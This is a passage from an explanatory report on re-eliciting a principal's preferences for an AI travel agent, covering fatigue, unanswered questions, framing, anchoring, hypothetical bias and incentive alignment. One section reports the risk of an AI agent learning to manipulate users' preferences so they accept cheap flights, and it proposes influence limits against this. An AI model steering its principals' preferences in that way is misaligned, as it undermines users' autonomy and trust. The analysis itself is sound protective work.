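The fall in the hotel study probably overstates how much less carefully people answered, though. Suppose one flight saves two hours at no extra cost, and the principal values an hour at 0.6 units of utility. They will take the faster flight 77% of the time. Now suppose one of the two flights, selected at random, is overnight, which the principal dislikes by 2 units. They will take the faster flight only 64% of the time on average. That is 14 points above an even split instead of 27, although the principal is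 choosing just as carefully. An agent can allow for this by including overnight flights in its model. However, people's ratings of the hotel rooms fell in a similar way, so some of the decline may still reflect less careful answers.

The cost of a lower scale is easy to calculate. With the scale *s* written out, the information matrix from earlier becomes

M = s² Σ p(1 − p) xxᵀ, where p = 1 / [1 + exp(−s βᵀx)]

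The scale is squared because it multiplies every difference between the options, and the matrix contains products of those differences. If the options are nearly balanced, p(1 − p) stays close to 0.25, so information is roughly proportional to the square of the scale. If one option is a clear favorite, lowering the scale also makes the answer harder to predict, which raises p(1 − p) and offsets part of the lost information.

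| Fall in scale | Rise in D-error with nearly balanced questions | With questions that split 82–18 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 13% |
| 20% | 56% | 31% |
| 30% | 104% | 59% |
| 50% | 300% | 174% |

D-error is inversely proportional to the number of times the agent asks the same set of questions, so a 56% rise in D-error means the agent needs 56% more answers for the same precision.

An easier question is the better choice when a harder one would lower the scale enough to outweigh its gain in efficiency. In the designs by Kessels and colleagues, holding two of six attributes constant meant that a survey needed 27% more respondents. With nearly balanced questions, varying all six loses that advantage if it lowers the scale by more than 11%, since 0.89² × 1.27 is about 1. The threshold was even lower in *Client preferences for HIV Care Coordination Program features in New York City*. Its design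 sometimes gave both options the same level of an attribute, which made it 88% as efficient as the software's alternative, so a 6% fall in scale would cancel the alternative's advantage.

Giving both options the same level on some attributes may also keep people answering. *Patient preferences for inflammatory bowel disease treatments*, a study protocol, cites evidence that this reduces dropout and makes choices more consistent. The survey in *Public preferences for policies promoting a healthy diet* held three of seven attributes equal in every question and used shades of purple to highlight differences in the rest. An AI travel agent could list once what two flights have in common, then show only the differences.

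Hard questions can bias estimates of people's preferences as well as make their answers noisier. Belzil and Jagelka (2024) estimate that ignoring errors from inattention in a complex but common type of question biases the median person's estimated risk aversion by 50%. The agent therefore can't assume that mistakes on hard questions will average out. It can compare the trade-offs implied by a few easy questions and by harder ones, and rely more on the easy questions if the results differ.

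### Allowing for unanswered questions

An agent that maximizes information gain may keep asking questions the principal doesn't want to answer. Fukuda and Inoue (2026), in *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences*, propose multiplying the gain by the chance of getting an answer:

effective information gain = chance of an answer × information gain

They estimate this chance separately for each number of options in a question:

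chance of an answer = (*a* + questions answered) / (*a* + *b* + questions asked)

Here *a* and *b* are the numbers of imaginary earlier questions that people answered and ignored, respectively. With *a* = 4 and *b* = 1, for example, the agent initially estimates an 80% chance of getting an answer. If the principal then answers one question and ignores two, the estimate falls to 5/8, or about 63%.

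In one simulation, a program asked 100 questions to learn how popular seven products were. Each question could show any two or more of the products.

| How the program chose questions | Final squared error |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.01304 |
| Highest information gain | 0.01519 |
| Highest effective gain, checking every question | 0.01192 |
| Highest effective gain, checking about two thirds of them | 0.01171 |

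Choosing questions only to maximize information gain produced a larger error than choosing them at random. Allowing for unanswered questions reduced the error to 9% below that of random questions. The quicker search did slightly better than the complete one, so differences that small are probably due to chance.

The program estimated a group's average preferences, which it assumed were fixed, and no real people took part. But the same calculation can help an agent with one principal. Suppose the agent is unsure how much the principal values an hour and a lie-flat seat. Asking for the best and worst of three flights yields 0.42 bits of information, while asking for a choice between two yields 0.16. If the principal answers the two-flight question 90% of the time, it yields an average of 0.14 bits each time the agent asks. The three-flight question is then better only if the principal answers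 it more than 34% of the time.

This rule counts a careless answer as a full answer. A lower scale reduces the information gain, so the agent should also calculate the gain using the scale it expects for each type of question.

Silence can also bias the estimates. Fukuda and Inoue leave the program's beliefs unchanged when nobody answers, which is right only if silence is unrelated to preferences. Suppose a principal values an hour at $60 on holiday and $100 on work trips, and takes equal numbers of both. If they answer 80% of the questions about holidays but only 20% of those about work trips, the average answer will be $68 instead of $80. An agent that favors the questions most likely to be answered will ask even more about holidays. It should therefore keep separate estimates for each kind of trip and accept a lower response rate for work trips.

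### One session or several weeks

The agent can ask its questions in one session or spread them over several weeks. A session interrupts the principal only once. Suppose $4 of the $5 cost assumed earlier for each question comes from the interruption and $1 from answering. Five separate questions then cost $25, while a session of five costs $9. But a question interrupts very little if the principal is already looking at flights, so five questions asked during five bookings might cost little more than $5 in total.

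Spreading the questions out gives the principal time to recover. In experiments on effort, some fatigue fades after a short rest, while some keeps building up during the task, so a brief pause may help less than waiting for another day. The review by Hess and colleagues includes a study in which answers got worse during an online survey but not during a mail survey. This may be because people can put a paper survey aside and return to it later, although the two surveys may also have attracted different people.

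But each separate question is in some ways a first question. First answers were the most informative in the study of presidential candidates but the least useful among the Danish travelers. *How Much Credence Does It Take?*, a study of beef buyers in Sweden, cites reports that people at first rely more on brand or country of origin than on price. A principal who sees one question a month might choose a familiar airline without comparing the flights. Using the same layout each time, alternating the order and showing flights from only one airline should reduce these problems.

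Waiting also has drawbacks, because the agent may make more wrong bookings before it has enough answers, and the principal's preferences may change again in the meantime. On the other hand, questions tied to real bookings cover more kinds of trips than a single session does. If an expensive booking is due soon, the agent could ask two or three questions now and save the rest for later bookings.

Preference questions also compete for attention with the agent's other requests. Microsoft's design guidance recommends keeping them short, infrequent and, where possible, optional, because they distract people from what they are trying to do. If the agent also asks for approval before each purchase, the principal may start pressing "yes" without reading, and could then do the same with a preference question that looks like an approval request. The agent can reduce this risk by showing two flights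 with equally prominent buttons instead of asking the principal to confirm the agent's guess.

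## Framing, order and preferences formed while answering

Even a rested and attentive principal may answer the same trade-off question differently when the agent words it differently. This matters more in re-elicitation than in a first questionnaire, because the agent compares new answers with old ones. If the wording has changed between rounds, its effect can look like preference drift.

### Five effects of wording

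In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One program had a certain result and the other was a gamble. When the certain result was described as 200 people living, 72% chose it. When the same result was described as 400 people dying, only 22% did. In 2014, the Many Labs project repeated the experiment with 36 samples and found the effect again, at about half its original size.

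A question about flights can also frame the same trade-off as a gain or a loss. "Pay $400 more to arrive five hours sooner" starts from the slow flight, while "Save $400 by arriving five hours later" starts from the fast one. Suppose the principal values an hour at $100 but weighs a loss 1.5 times as heavily as an equal gain. The principal will pay at most $67 for each hour saved but want at least $150 for each hour lost. An agent that switched from the first wording to the second would conclude that the value of an hour had more than doubled.

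Defaults have a similar effect. Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein (2003) asked people online whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed, compared with 82% when they had to opt out and 79% when there was no default. A 2019 meta-analysis of 58 default experiments found that defaults had a substantial effect on average, though it varied widely between studies. Defaults had more effect when people saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo. An agent that labels a flight "your usual choice" may suggest both.

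Suppose the label makes the cheaper flight as attractive as a $50 discount would. Asked whether to pay $400 to save five hours, a principal who values an hour at $100 takes the faster flight 62% of the time instead of 73%, and the estimated value of an hour falls to $90. Asked whether to pay $80 to save one hour, the same principal takes the faster flight 43% of the time instead of 55%, and the estimate falls to $50. Larger trade-offs therefore reduce this bias as well as the noise.

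An anchor is a number that pulls later estimates toward it. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (*Coherent Arbitrariness*, 2003) asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of six products at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay. Those with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of $26.18 for a trackball and $55.64 for a keyboard, compared with $8.64 and $16.09 for those in the bottom fifth.

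Later studies mostly found weaker effects. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) combined 53 studies of what people would pay or accept and found a moderate effect overall. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) describes earlier results for willingness to pay as inconsistent, although anchoring is robust in classic estimation tasks. A broader meta-analysis, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, found a large average effect even after allowing for publication bias, but reduced or no effects when the anchor was a random number. This is only partly reassuring for an agent, because the numbers it shows aren't random. A principal who sees an offer to save an hour for $80 may reasonably take $80 as a normal price.

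A decoy is an option clearly worse than one of the others but not worse than all of them. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto showed in 1982 that adding a decoy can draw people toward the option that beats it. For example, a flight as fast as the $900 one but priced at $950 might make the $900 flight look like a bargain. The logit model can't represent this, because it assumes that a third option leaves the odds between the first two unchanged. The agent would therefore attribute the effect to the principal's partworths. In 2014, Shane Frederick and colleagues found that the effect depended largely on describing every attribute with a number, and mostly disappeared when people saw or experienced the products. Flight listings consist mainly of numbers, so choices between flights may be prone to the effect.

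The order of the options also affects choices, as it did for the Danish travelers who kept choosing the one on the left. Evidence on the order of attributes is mixed. Shelley Farrar and Mandy Ryan found no significant effect in a 1999 health survey, while Trine Kjær and colleagues found in 2006 that people were more sensitive to price when it came last.

### "Do you still prefer the cheaper flight?"

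This question makes the old preference the default, and "yes" is the easiest reply. The agent also learns little from a "yes". A principal who now values an hour at $100 still prefers the cheaper flight when the faster one costs $150 per hour saved, so they could truthfully answer "yes" both before and after the change.

The closest tests come from panel surveys, which question the same people every year or so. Jäckle and Eckman (2016), in *Is that still the same?*, compared several ways of reminding people of their last answer. In a German telephone survey of 1,325 people, they checked answers about jobs and benefits against official records. People reported fewer changes with every kind of reminder than when asked afresh. Overall, the answers implied the same changes as the records about 85% of the time, with no significant difference between the wordings. But when someone's situation had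 stayed the same, "Is that still the case?" and "Has that changed?" produced more correct answers than a question with no reminder.

Jäckle and Eckman recommend "Is that still the case?", partly because "Has that changed?" led some people in their British surveys to report a change and then give the same answer as before. Al Baghal (2016), in *The Impact of Dependent Interviewing Wording and Survey Factors on Reporting*, found a difference between the two wordings only in face-to-face interviews. Follow-up questions about the current situation removed it.

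These results give weaker support for using "still" in questions about preferences. People already know whether they have a job, but they may have to work out what an hour is worth while answering, and Al Baghal notes that wording generally affects attitudes more than facts. The main concern in a panel survey is also different: it is to avoid reporting changes that didn't happen, while a false "no change" is a bigger problem for an agent that already has signs of drift. Jäckle and Eckman cite two panels that accidentally reminded some people of wrong answers, and most of those people didn't correct them.

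Asking directly about the change isn't a good alternative. In *Asking about Attitude Change*, Graham and Coppock (2021) found that poll questions about whether a piece of news would make people more or less likely to support a politician give biased results. They compared these questions with a format that asks for people's attitudes with and without the news and takes the difference. An agent can similarly ask what the principal would choose now and calculate the change itself.

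The table shows three ways of asking.

| Question | What could shift the answer |
|---|---|
| "Do you still prefer the cheaper flight?" | The old preference is the default |
| "Which would you take: nine hours for $500, or four hours for $900?" | The order of the flights and the prices shown |
| "You recently swapped two slow flights. Which of these would you take?" | The wish to be consistent with the swaps |

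The second version is the most neutral because it gives each flight's total price and duration, so neither flight is the starting point. The third explains why the agent is asking, but also hints at the answer. A general explanation, such as "Your answer will help me choose future flights", avoids the hint but might still change the answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that people sometimes override their own judgment when they know they are training a system. A principal might choose the cheaper flight because they think they ought to want it. The general explanation is probably worth this risk, because the principal should know that their answer will affect real bookings.

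### Does the preference exist before the question?

*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews evidence that people often form their preferences while answering. So far we have instead assumed that the principal already has a preference and that bad wording distorts it.

In one experiment, visitors to a Las Vegas casino chose between a bet with a high chance of a modest prize and a bet with a low chance of a large one. They also stated the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. They chose the two bets about equally often, but 88% of the time they set a higher price on the one with the large prize. Even among people who had chosen the safer bet, 87% priced the other one higher. Economists tried to eliminate these reversals by raising the stakes, allowing people to be indifferent, and running the experiment themselves, but the reversals persisted.

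The main cause seems to be that a question about money draws attention to amounts of money. In a later study, reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like restaurant meals instead of cash. Reversals also occur without risk. People chose $1,600 in a year and a half over $2,500 in five years 74% of the time, but put a higher price on the later payment 75% of the time.

An agent that used choice questions last spring and now asks "How much would you pay to save an hour?" could therefore find a difference even if the person's preferences haven't changed. To measure drift, it should repeat the old form of question. Any bias in that form will largely cancel out when the two estimates are compared, though it will remain in the new estimate. If the old questions were badly worded, the agent should switch to better ones and widen the uncertainty around its old estimate to allow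 for the change in questions.

To explain why constructed preferences can look stable, Ariely and colleagues suggest that people have a range of acceptable prices instead of a single value. A person may accept or refuse a price inside the range, but that answer then becomes a precedent for later ones. Suppose a principal would accept any value for an hour between $60 and $100. If the agent first asks about $90 and the principal says "no", later answers will imply a value below $90. If it first asks about $70 and the principal says "yes", they will imply a value above $70. Both series will be consistent, so consistency alone doesn't show that the principal had a definite value. The agent can test for this by starting its next session at a different price.

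Many trade-offs also appear to be stable. In the social security experiment, the top fifth of students offered about three times as much as the bottom fifth, but both groups valued the keyboard at roughly twice the trackball, and more than 95% of all students valued the keyboard more. Ratios between goods were therefore much steadier than dollar amounts. This is a problem for an agent that tracks the dollar value of an hour, even though that measure has the advantage of not depending on scale. If the dollar values of time, seats and lounges all rise together, the agent should suspect an anchor or a change in the price partworth before it concludes that the principal cares more about all three.

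Experience may also reduce preference reversals. Slovic describes two studies in which reversals disappeared in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. A frequent traveler gets plenty of repetition and some feedback. Simon and colleagues (2008) found that changes in people's preferences while they reached a decision faded within a week, and within 15 minutes in a second experiment, which suggests that people had baseline preferences to return to.

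An agent can reasonably treat a principal's preference as a range, with the principal surer at the ends than in the middle. On that view, answers about $20 or $200 an hour will be reliable, but repeated answers about $80 may only reflect how the principal first settled the question.

### When the principal has to learn something first

Some preferences appear only when an option violates them. Faltings, Pu and Zhang (2005), in *Agile Preference Models based on Soft Constraints*, give the example of a traveler who doesn't think to mention connecting airports until a tool proposes one they dislike. The researchers also show how a question can force a misleading answer. In their example, a traveler wants to arrive by 15:00, but the tool asks only about departure. The traveler assumes the trip takes five hours and answers 10:00, so the tool misses a new direct flight that leaves at 12:30 and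 lands at 14:30. Faltings and colleagues recommend showing complete examples and letting people add, change or withdraw preferences as they react.

Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, tested whether AI agents can help people form preferences as they answer. They divide product features into those people can state a preference about when asked, those they need to see examples of first, and those they need explained first. In a study of 25 people shopping for an imaginary sweater, every participant asked for examples or an explanation at least once. They could then state a preference in 85% of the cases where they had asked for examples and 75% of those where they had asked for an explanation.

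Their benchmark, CoShop, simulates shoppers looking for clothes, films or books. Each shopper has a target item but at first knows only a few of their own preferences. The agent has up to five turns of conversation, then recommends five items, and the shopper picks one using only the preferences they have learned so far. Saracay and colleagues tested two Claude models (Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1 mini and the open model gpt-oss-120b), all older than today's leading models. The best result was 56%, by GPT-5.2 on clothes, but it scored 21% on films and 6% on books.

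Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94% of the time when it received all the preferences at the start, but the shoppers it talked to picked the right item only 28% of the time, so the agents' searching was not the main problem. No model helped shoppers discover more than 54% of their preferences on average. The models asked many questions but typically gave no technical explanations, and GPT-5.2 used a fifth of its questions to confirm something shoppers had already said. Incomplete or inaccurate descriptions also kept shoppers from recognizing the right item. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions of example items with complete ones, its average accuracy rose from 36% to 46%.

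Two models were tested with access to the shopper's past ratings or purchases. With that access, their accuracy was lower in all three product categories, and shoppers discovered fewer of their preferences. A travel agent with a long booking history could have the same problem if it relies on the history instead of telling the principal about new options.

CoShop partly assumes its conclusion, because its shoppers can learn some preferences only from examples or explanations. Their preferences also never change once formed, so the benchmark doesn't test re-elicitation. But it does suggest that an agent should explain a new kind of option before asking the principal to choose. For example, if an airline introduces a cheap fare with a self-transfer, the agent should explain that the principal must collect their bags and may have to buy a new ticket if the first flight is late. Without this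 explanation, the choice will mostly reflect the price.

### Teaching people to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried changing how people answer to fit the statistical model, whereas the usual approach is to change the model to fit people's answers. Participants learned a delivery game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gets 50 for reaching its goal. Participants then compared pairs of short paths. One model assumes that people prefer the path that earns more points along the way. The other, the regret model, assumes that they prefer the path whose decisions come closer to the best possible ones.

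The two models can also differ on travel. If a principal barely makes a tight connection, the trip went well but the booking may have been a bad decision. The principal could therefore answer "How was the trip?" and "Was this a good booking?" differently, and the agent should learn mainly from the answer to the second question.

The researchers tested three ways of influencing the answers:

- Showing people each path's points or regret moved their answers significantly toward the corresponding model. Each group had about 40 people.
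- Training people to calculate one of the two also worked, with 10 people per group. When they then judged paths in a different game, only the training on points still had a significant effect. Calculating regret may have been too tiring.
- Changing the question had a small effect, with nine people per group. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" significantly moved answers toward the points model. "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect.

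In a version of the game with an element of chance, a new group answered the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which was meant to encourage a third way of judging paths. The only significant shift was toward the regret model, which the question wasn't meant to encourage. Wording can therefore change answers in ways its designer didn't intend.

The agents that learned from the influenced answers usually, but not always, performed better. People trained to count points followed the points model closely, yet the agent learned less useful goals from their answers than from the untrained group's. Making answers fit the model more closely is therefore not enough to justify an intervention.

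The game also had an official scoring system, which all participants learned, so the researchers could check what the agent had learned against it. For a principal's preferences, there is no such standard to check against. Suppose a travel agent prints "$80 per hour saved" beside each faster flight. If the principal was trying to weigh total time against money but kept making arithmetic errors, the label removes noise. But if the principal cares about getting home before the children go to bed, the label imposes the designer's assumption that all hours are alike. The answers will fit the logit model better in both cases. The agent can distinguish the cases by checking whether answers given with the label also better predict bookings the principal makes without it.

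### What a question does afterwards

A question can also change what people do next. In a 1993 study, Vicki Morwitz and colleagues found that 3.3% of households asked about their plans to buy a car bought one within six months, compared with 2.4% of those not asked. Later meta-analyses found that such effects are small on average. The travel agent risks counting the same evidence twice. If a question about fast flights prompts the principal to book one the next day, the booking partly repeats the answer. Bookings made a few weeks later are better evidence.

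A more serious risk is that the agent learns to steer users' preferences. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) explains that a recommender trained to keep users engaged over the long term has an incentive to move them toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. In the paper's simulations, reinforcement learning drove users' preferences to a single point. An AI travel agent rewarded for bookings that users don't correct could learn to make them content with cheap, plentiful flights. This could happen without the agent planning it. If a company tested many wordings of a question and kept the one followed by the fewest corrections, it might select "Do you still prefer the cheaper flight?" because people who have just said yes are less likely to swap the next cheap flight.

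The paper proposes training a model on past interactions to predict how preferences would develop with and without a given recommender, then penalizing the difference. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) turns the same comparison into a limit:

influence at time *t* = distance between (expected preferences with the system, expected preferences under a baseline)

The designer sets one limit on the agent's influence in any single step and another on its total influence over a period. For an AI travel agent, the baseline for measuring influence could be the answers similar users give to neutral questions. If an hour seems to be worth $80 to those users and $65 to users who get the agent's own wording, the wording has an influence of $15.

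A limit of zero would be too strict, because people often consent to a system changing their preferences. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points this out and concludes that designers need to know which changes people want. Most principals would welcome an explanation of the risk of self-transfers, even though it will probably change what they choose. They would be less likely to welcome an agent that mentions the risk only when trying to sell a more expensive ticket.

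### Counter-measures

The simplest precaution is to alternate or randomize which flight comes first, as with tired principals. Language models can favor a position too, so Saracay and colleagues randomized the order of items for their simulated shoppers. But the agent should keep the order of the attributes fixed. With only five questions, moving the price around makes the flights harder to compare, and a new attribute order could itself make the answers differ from last year's.

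Mirrored wording means asking a question in two versions, each favoring a different option. For example, a principal who values an hour at $100 may be choosing between a slow flight and a fast one that saves five hours for $400 more. If a "usual choice" label makes a flight worth $50 more to them, they will choose the fast flight 62% of the time when the label is on the slow one and 82% when it is on the fast one. Averaging the two on the logit scale recovers the true rate without a label, 73%. One principal can't answer enough questions for this to work well, but a company could give different wordings to different users, measure the effect and correct for it.

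A balanced question offers two equally prominent answers instead of asking for a yes or no. In the panel surveys, respondents reported similar numbers of changes whether they were asked "Is this still the same or has it changed?" or the same question with the answers reversed, so the order seems to matter little, at least for facts. Showing two flights side by side also avoids labeling either answer as a change. Leaving out any flight that is clearly worse than another removes decoys.

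Finally, a separate system can write the question instead of the agent that drifted. An agent that believes an hour is worth $60 may describe the cheaper flight as normal without being told to. Jäckle and Eckman cite a similar problem in recordings from an English panel, where interviewers who could see the previous answer often turned the question into a statement for people to confirm. The separate system should therefore receive the two flights but not the old preference. This argument is by analogy, since the recordings don't show how well a separate system would work. A second language model would also have its own biases, so a fixed template is safer for routine questions.

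## Whether hypothetical answers predict real choices

Answers to even a neutrally worded question can be unreliable, because a wrong answer has no consequences for the principal. A principal may say they would pay $400 to arrive five hours sooner, then hesitate when the agent is about to charge their card. Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, found that this gap between stated and real choices, called hypothetical bias, depends on what researchers measure, so the same answers can be accurate on one measure and inaccurate on another.

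### Whether to buy, and which one

Suppose a principal says a weekend trip is worth $600 to them with a slow flight and $700 with one that saves an hour. When they have to pay, the figures are $500 and $600. Their hypothetical answers overstate the value of the trip by $100, but the saved hour is worth $100 in both cases.

An agent choosing between flights for a trip the principal has already planned will still choose correctly, because the same error applies to both flights and cancels out. But an agent allowed to book the trip whenever it finds a good fare will pay $550 for the slow flight, even though the principal would rather stay at home.

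Some studies of food show this pattern. Haghani and colleagues describe an experiment by Jayson Lusk and Ted Schroeder (2004) in which people choosing hypothetically between beef steaks overstated how likely they were to buy one at all, but showed no significant bias in what they would pay for particular attributes of the steak. A 2006 study of salmon had the same result. Hypothetical choices can greatly overstate how many people will pay at all. In a study of donations to restore land after wildfires, the share of people who opted to pay was three times as high when no money changed hands.

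Survey estimates of the value of time are less reliable. David Brownstone and colleagues (2003) found that drivers' real choices in a US road-pricing project implied a substantially higher value of time than their survey answers did. In a 2019 laboratory experiment by Krčál and colleagues, the real and hypothetical choices differed only in that the real ones affected people's waiting time and money. The value people placed on avoiding an unexpected wait in the hypothetical choices was 70% of the value in the real ones.

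At that rate, a principal who values an hour at $100 would seem to value it at $70. The agent would still book the slower flight when saving an hour costs $80, and might conclude that little had changed since the estimate of $60. But it can't correct for this by raising every answer. In an Australian study of how people choose to travel, the stated value of time was close to the real one for cars and significantly too high for public transport.

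### How large the bias is

*A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) compared what people said they would pay with what they paid. It used 83 comparisons from 28 studies, all of which asked for both amounts in the same way. On average, the stated amount was 2.60 times the real one, but the median ratio was 1.35. A few extreme results, including one ratio of 25, account for much of the difference between the mean and the median.

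*Understanding hypothetical bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) covered 131 published and unpublished studies. People said they would spend about twice as much as they actually did, according to a university news release about the work, *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (Crane, 2018).

Kanya et al. (2019) pooled studies of contingent valuation, which usually asks people what they would pay for one good instead of having them choose between several. In *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020) left out public goods such as nature conservation and found the smallest average bias of the four.

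| Meta-analysis | Evidence | Stated amount divided by real amount |
|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues | 28 studies, public and private goods | Median 1.35, mean 2.60 |
| Penn and Hu | 131 studies, public and private goods | About 2 |
| Kanya et al. | Contingent valuation | 1.79 |
| Schmidt and Bijmolt | 77 studies, private goods | 1.21 |

Part of the disagreement comes from different ways of summarizing the ratios. If three studies find ratios of 1, 1.35 and 10, their mean is 4.1 and their median is 1.35. Schmidt and Bijmolt averaged the logarithms of the ratios, which would give 2.4 here, and dropped two extreme results. Kanya et al. report a pooled ratio of 1.79 and a simple average of 3.2 for the same studies.

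The bias also depends on the type of good. People may overstate their support for a good cause because it makes them look or feel generous. In a pair of experiments that Haghani and colleagues describe, the bias was significant for contributions to a wildlife campaign but not for a voucher that people would use themselves. Schmidt and Bijmolt found more bias for specialty goods, which take a lot of effort to choose, than for everyday ones. The bias also varies with the amount of money. The simplest model in the analysis by Murphy and colleagues predicts almost no bias when people say $10, but when they say $32.50 it predicts that the stated amount is twice the real one.

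A flight is a private purchase, so 21% is the most relevant of these averages. But it concerns what people would pay for a whole product, while the agent asks about trade-offs within a product.

The meta-analyses seem to disagree about whether choice questions reduce bias, but they classify questions differently. Murphy and colleagues and Penn and Hu found less bias with choice questions, while Schmidt and Bijmolt found about 10 percentage points more bias with indirect methods, mainly conjoint analysis, than with direct questions. A question such as "Would you buy this for $20?" counts as a choice question for Murphy and colleagues but as a direct question for Schmidt and Bijmolt.

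Most of the conjoint studies that Schmidt and Bijmolt included also calculate willingness to pay by finding the price at which buying the product is just as good as buying nothing. If survey respondents are too reluctant to pick "none of these", every product will look more valuable than it is, even if the survey measures the trade-offs between attributes correctly. The extra 10 points are therefore a reason for caution when an agent is deciding whether to buy, but much less so when it is deciding which flight to book.

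Haghani and colleagues looked only at choice experiments. They didn't calculate an average, because the 57 studies they reviewed measured bias in too many different ways. Results varied by field. Seven of the ten health studies found little or no bias, 11 of the 18 consumer studies found strong evidence of it, and only two of the 14 transport studies found none, neither of which involved money. The health studies mostly compared answers with real medical decisions, whereas many of the others compared them with choices in a laboratory, which may partly explain why results differed between fields.

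### Predictions tested against behavior

Several Swiss towns used to vote by secret ballot on whether individual immigrants could become citizens. In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) asked survey respondents to judge hypothetical applicants and compared the effect of each attribute, such as country of origin, with its effect in the real votes. The most accurate format showed two applicants side by side, and its estimates were within two percentage points of the real effects on average.

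This supports showing the principal two complete flights side by side. But the survey took place years after the votes, and nobody had to pay to vote. The researchers also compared averages across many people, and errors that cancel in a large group won't necessarily cancel in five answers from one principal.

Haghani and colleagues cite a 2018 review of health research by Matthew Quaife and colleagues, which found that choice experiments were generally good at identifying individuals who went on to accept a treatment or service, but worse at identifying those who declined. The steak study found the same weakness, which is another reason for a travel agent to be cautious about a "yes" to an extra trip.

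The laptop-bag survey that Hauser and Toubia reanalyzed also included a real purchase. In the original study, published in 2003, Olivier Toubia, Duncan Simester, John Hauser and Ely Dahan asked 330 people about features such as handles and pockets, then gave them $100 to spend on a real bag. Questions chosen by a polyhedral method predicted these purchases better than the alternatives did, and later sales of the bags were consistent with the survey's predictions. But the purchase came soon after the questions, and people may spend a researcher's money more freely than their own. The study is therefore better evidence about which questions predict best than about how large hypothetical bias is.

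Predictions can also go out of date. A 2013 study of consumers' preferences for socially responsible companies predicted market shares very accurately at first, but the real shares later changed in ways the survey couldn't reproduce. This may be drift rather than hypothetical bias, and it is a reason for an agent to keep comparing its predictions with new bookings.

### Making an answer count

The most direct remedy is to give answers consequences. In 2005, Min Ding, Rajdeep Grewal and John Liechty proposed picking one of a person's choices at random and carrying it out, a method known as incentive alignment. Since any choice might be carried out, people do best by answering every question honestly. In the researchers' experiments with food, incentive-aligned answers predicted people's later choices better than hypothetical answers did. Haghani and colleagues describe a similar result for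 a new music streaming service, where incentive-aligned answers better predicted what the same people did five months after its launch.

A travel agent is well placed to use this method, because it is going to book a flight anyway. Before a trip, it could:

1. Find three pairs of flights that the principal could take and that are available to book.
2. Explain that it will book the flight chosen in one of the three questions, without deciding which question yet.
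3. Record all three answers, then pick a question at random.
4. Book the chosen flight and tell the principal.

Suppose that in one question the principal can pay $400 more for a flight that is five hours shorter, and they value an hour at $100. Carelessly choosing the slow flight would cost them $100 if the agent booked it, so the expected cost of that answer is $33. If the question were hypothetical, the mistake would have no immediate cost.

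The random choice is important because if the agent always booked the cheapest of the three chosen flights, a principal who cared about speed would have a reason to pick the expensive flight every time, even when the cheaper one was better value. The agent also has to be able to keep its promise, so if a fare might rise while the principal is answering, the agent should hold the fare or leave out that pair. It should still let the principal cancel after a genuine mistake, though free cancellation gives the principal less reason to answer carefully.

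If this seems too elaborate, the agent can ask one question about the current booking and act on the answer, which gives the principal good reason to answer carefully. But the question can only cover the trade-offs available that day, which may not be the ones the agent most needs to learn about. The agent can also ask one or two hypothetical questions and give those answers less weight.

A third possibility is to adapt a lottery that economists use to measure willingness to pay. A person names the highest price they would pay, the experimenter draws a price at random, and the person buys the product at the drawn price if it is no higher than the price they named. An agent booking flights can use airline fares in place of the random draw. The principal might say, "Book the faster flight if it costs at most $200 more."

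If saving two hours is worth $200 to the principal, naming any limit other than $200 can only hurt them. With a limit of $150, they would miss a faster flight that costs $180 more, and lose $20 of value. With a limit of $250, they might pay $220 for something worth $200. Naming the true value is best only if the fare doesn't depend on the answer. If the airline could see the limit, or if the agent earned a commission on expensive flights, the principal would have a reason to name a lower one. As with any question that asks for a price, the agent shouldn't compare the answer with old answers to choice questions.

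Consequences make people more careful but don't guarantee good answers. Haghani and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment in which the researchers set each option's value to the participants, so they knew which option was best. Participants often failed to choose it, and paying them according to their choices didn't help. If the principal can't easily work out which flight suits them better, the agent should simplify the question before it attaches larger consequences to the answer.

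### Warnings, consequential wording and certainty ratings

Other remedies change only what respondents read or answer. In cheap talk, researchers warn respondents before they start that people tend to overstate what they would pay. In consequential wording, researchers stress that the answers will have an effect. In a certainty follow-up, researchers ask respondents how sure they are of an answer, then discount the answers they are unsure of.

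Crane gives Penn and Hu's estimates of how much each method reduces the gap between stated and real spending. The dollar figures apply these estimates to a person who says they would pay $200 but actually pays $100.

| Method | Reduction in the gap | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | 41% | $59 |
| Consequential wording | 95% | $5 |
| Certainty follow-up | 99% | $1 |

The evidence from choice experiments is less impressive. In the second part of their review, Haghani and colleagues examined 56 tests of ten kinds of remedy. About half had no real choices for comparison. In those, the researchers assumed people overstate what they would pay, and counted a lower figure as an improvement. That is a poor test for the value of time, which people often understate.

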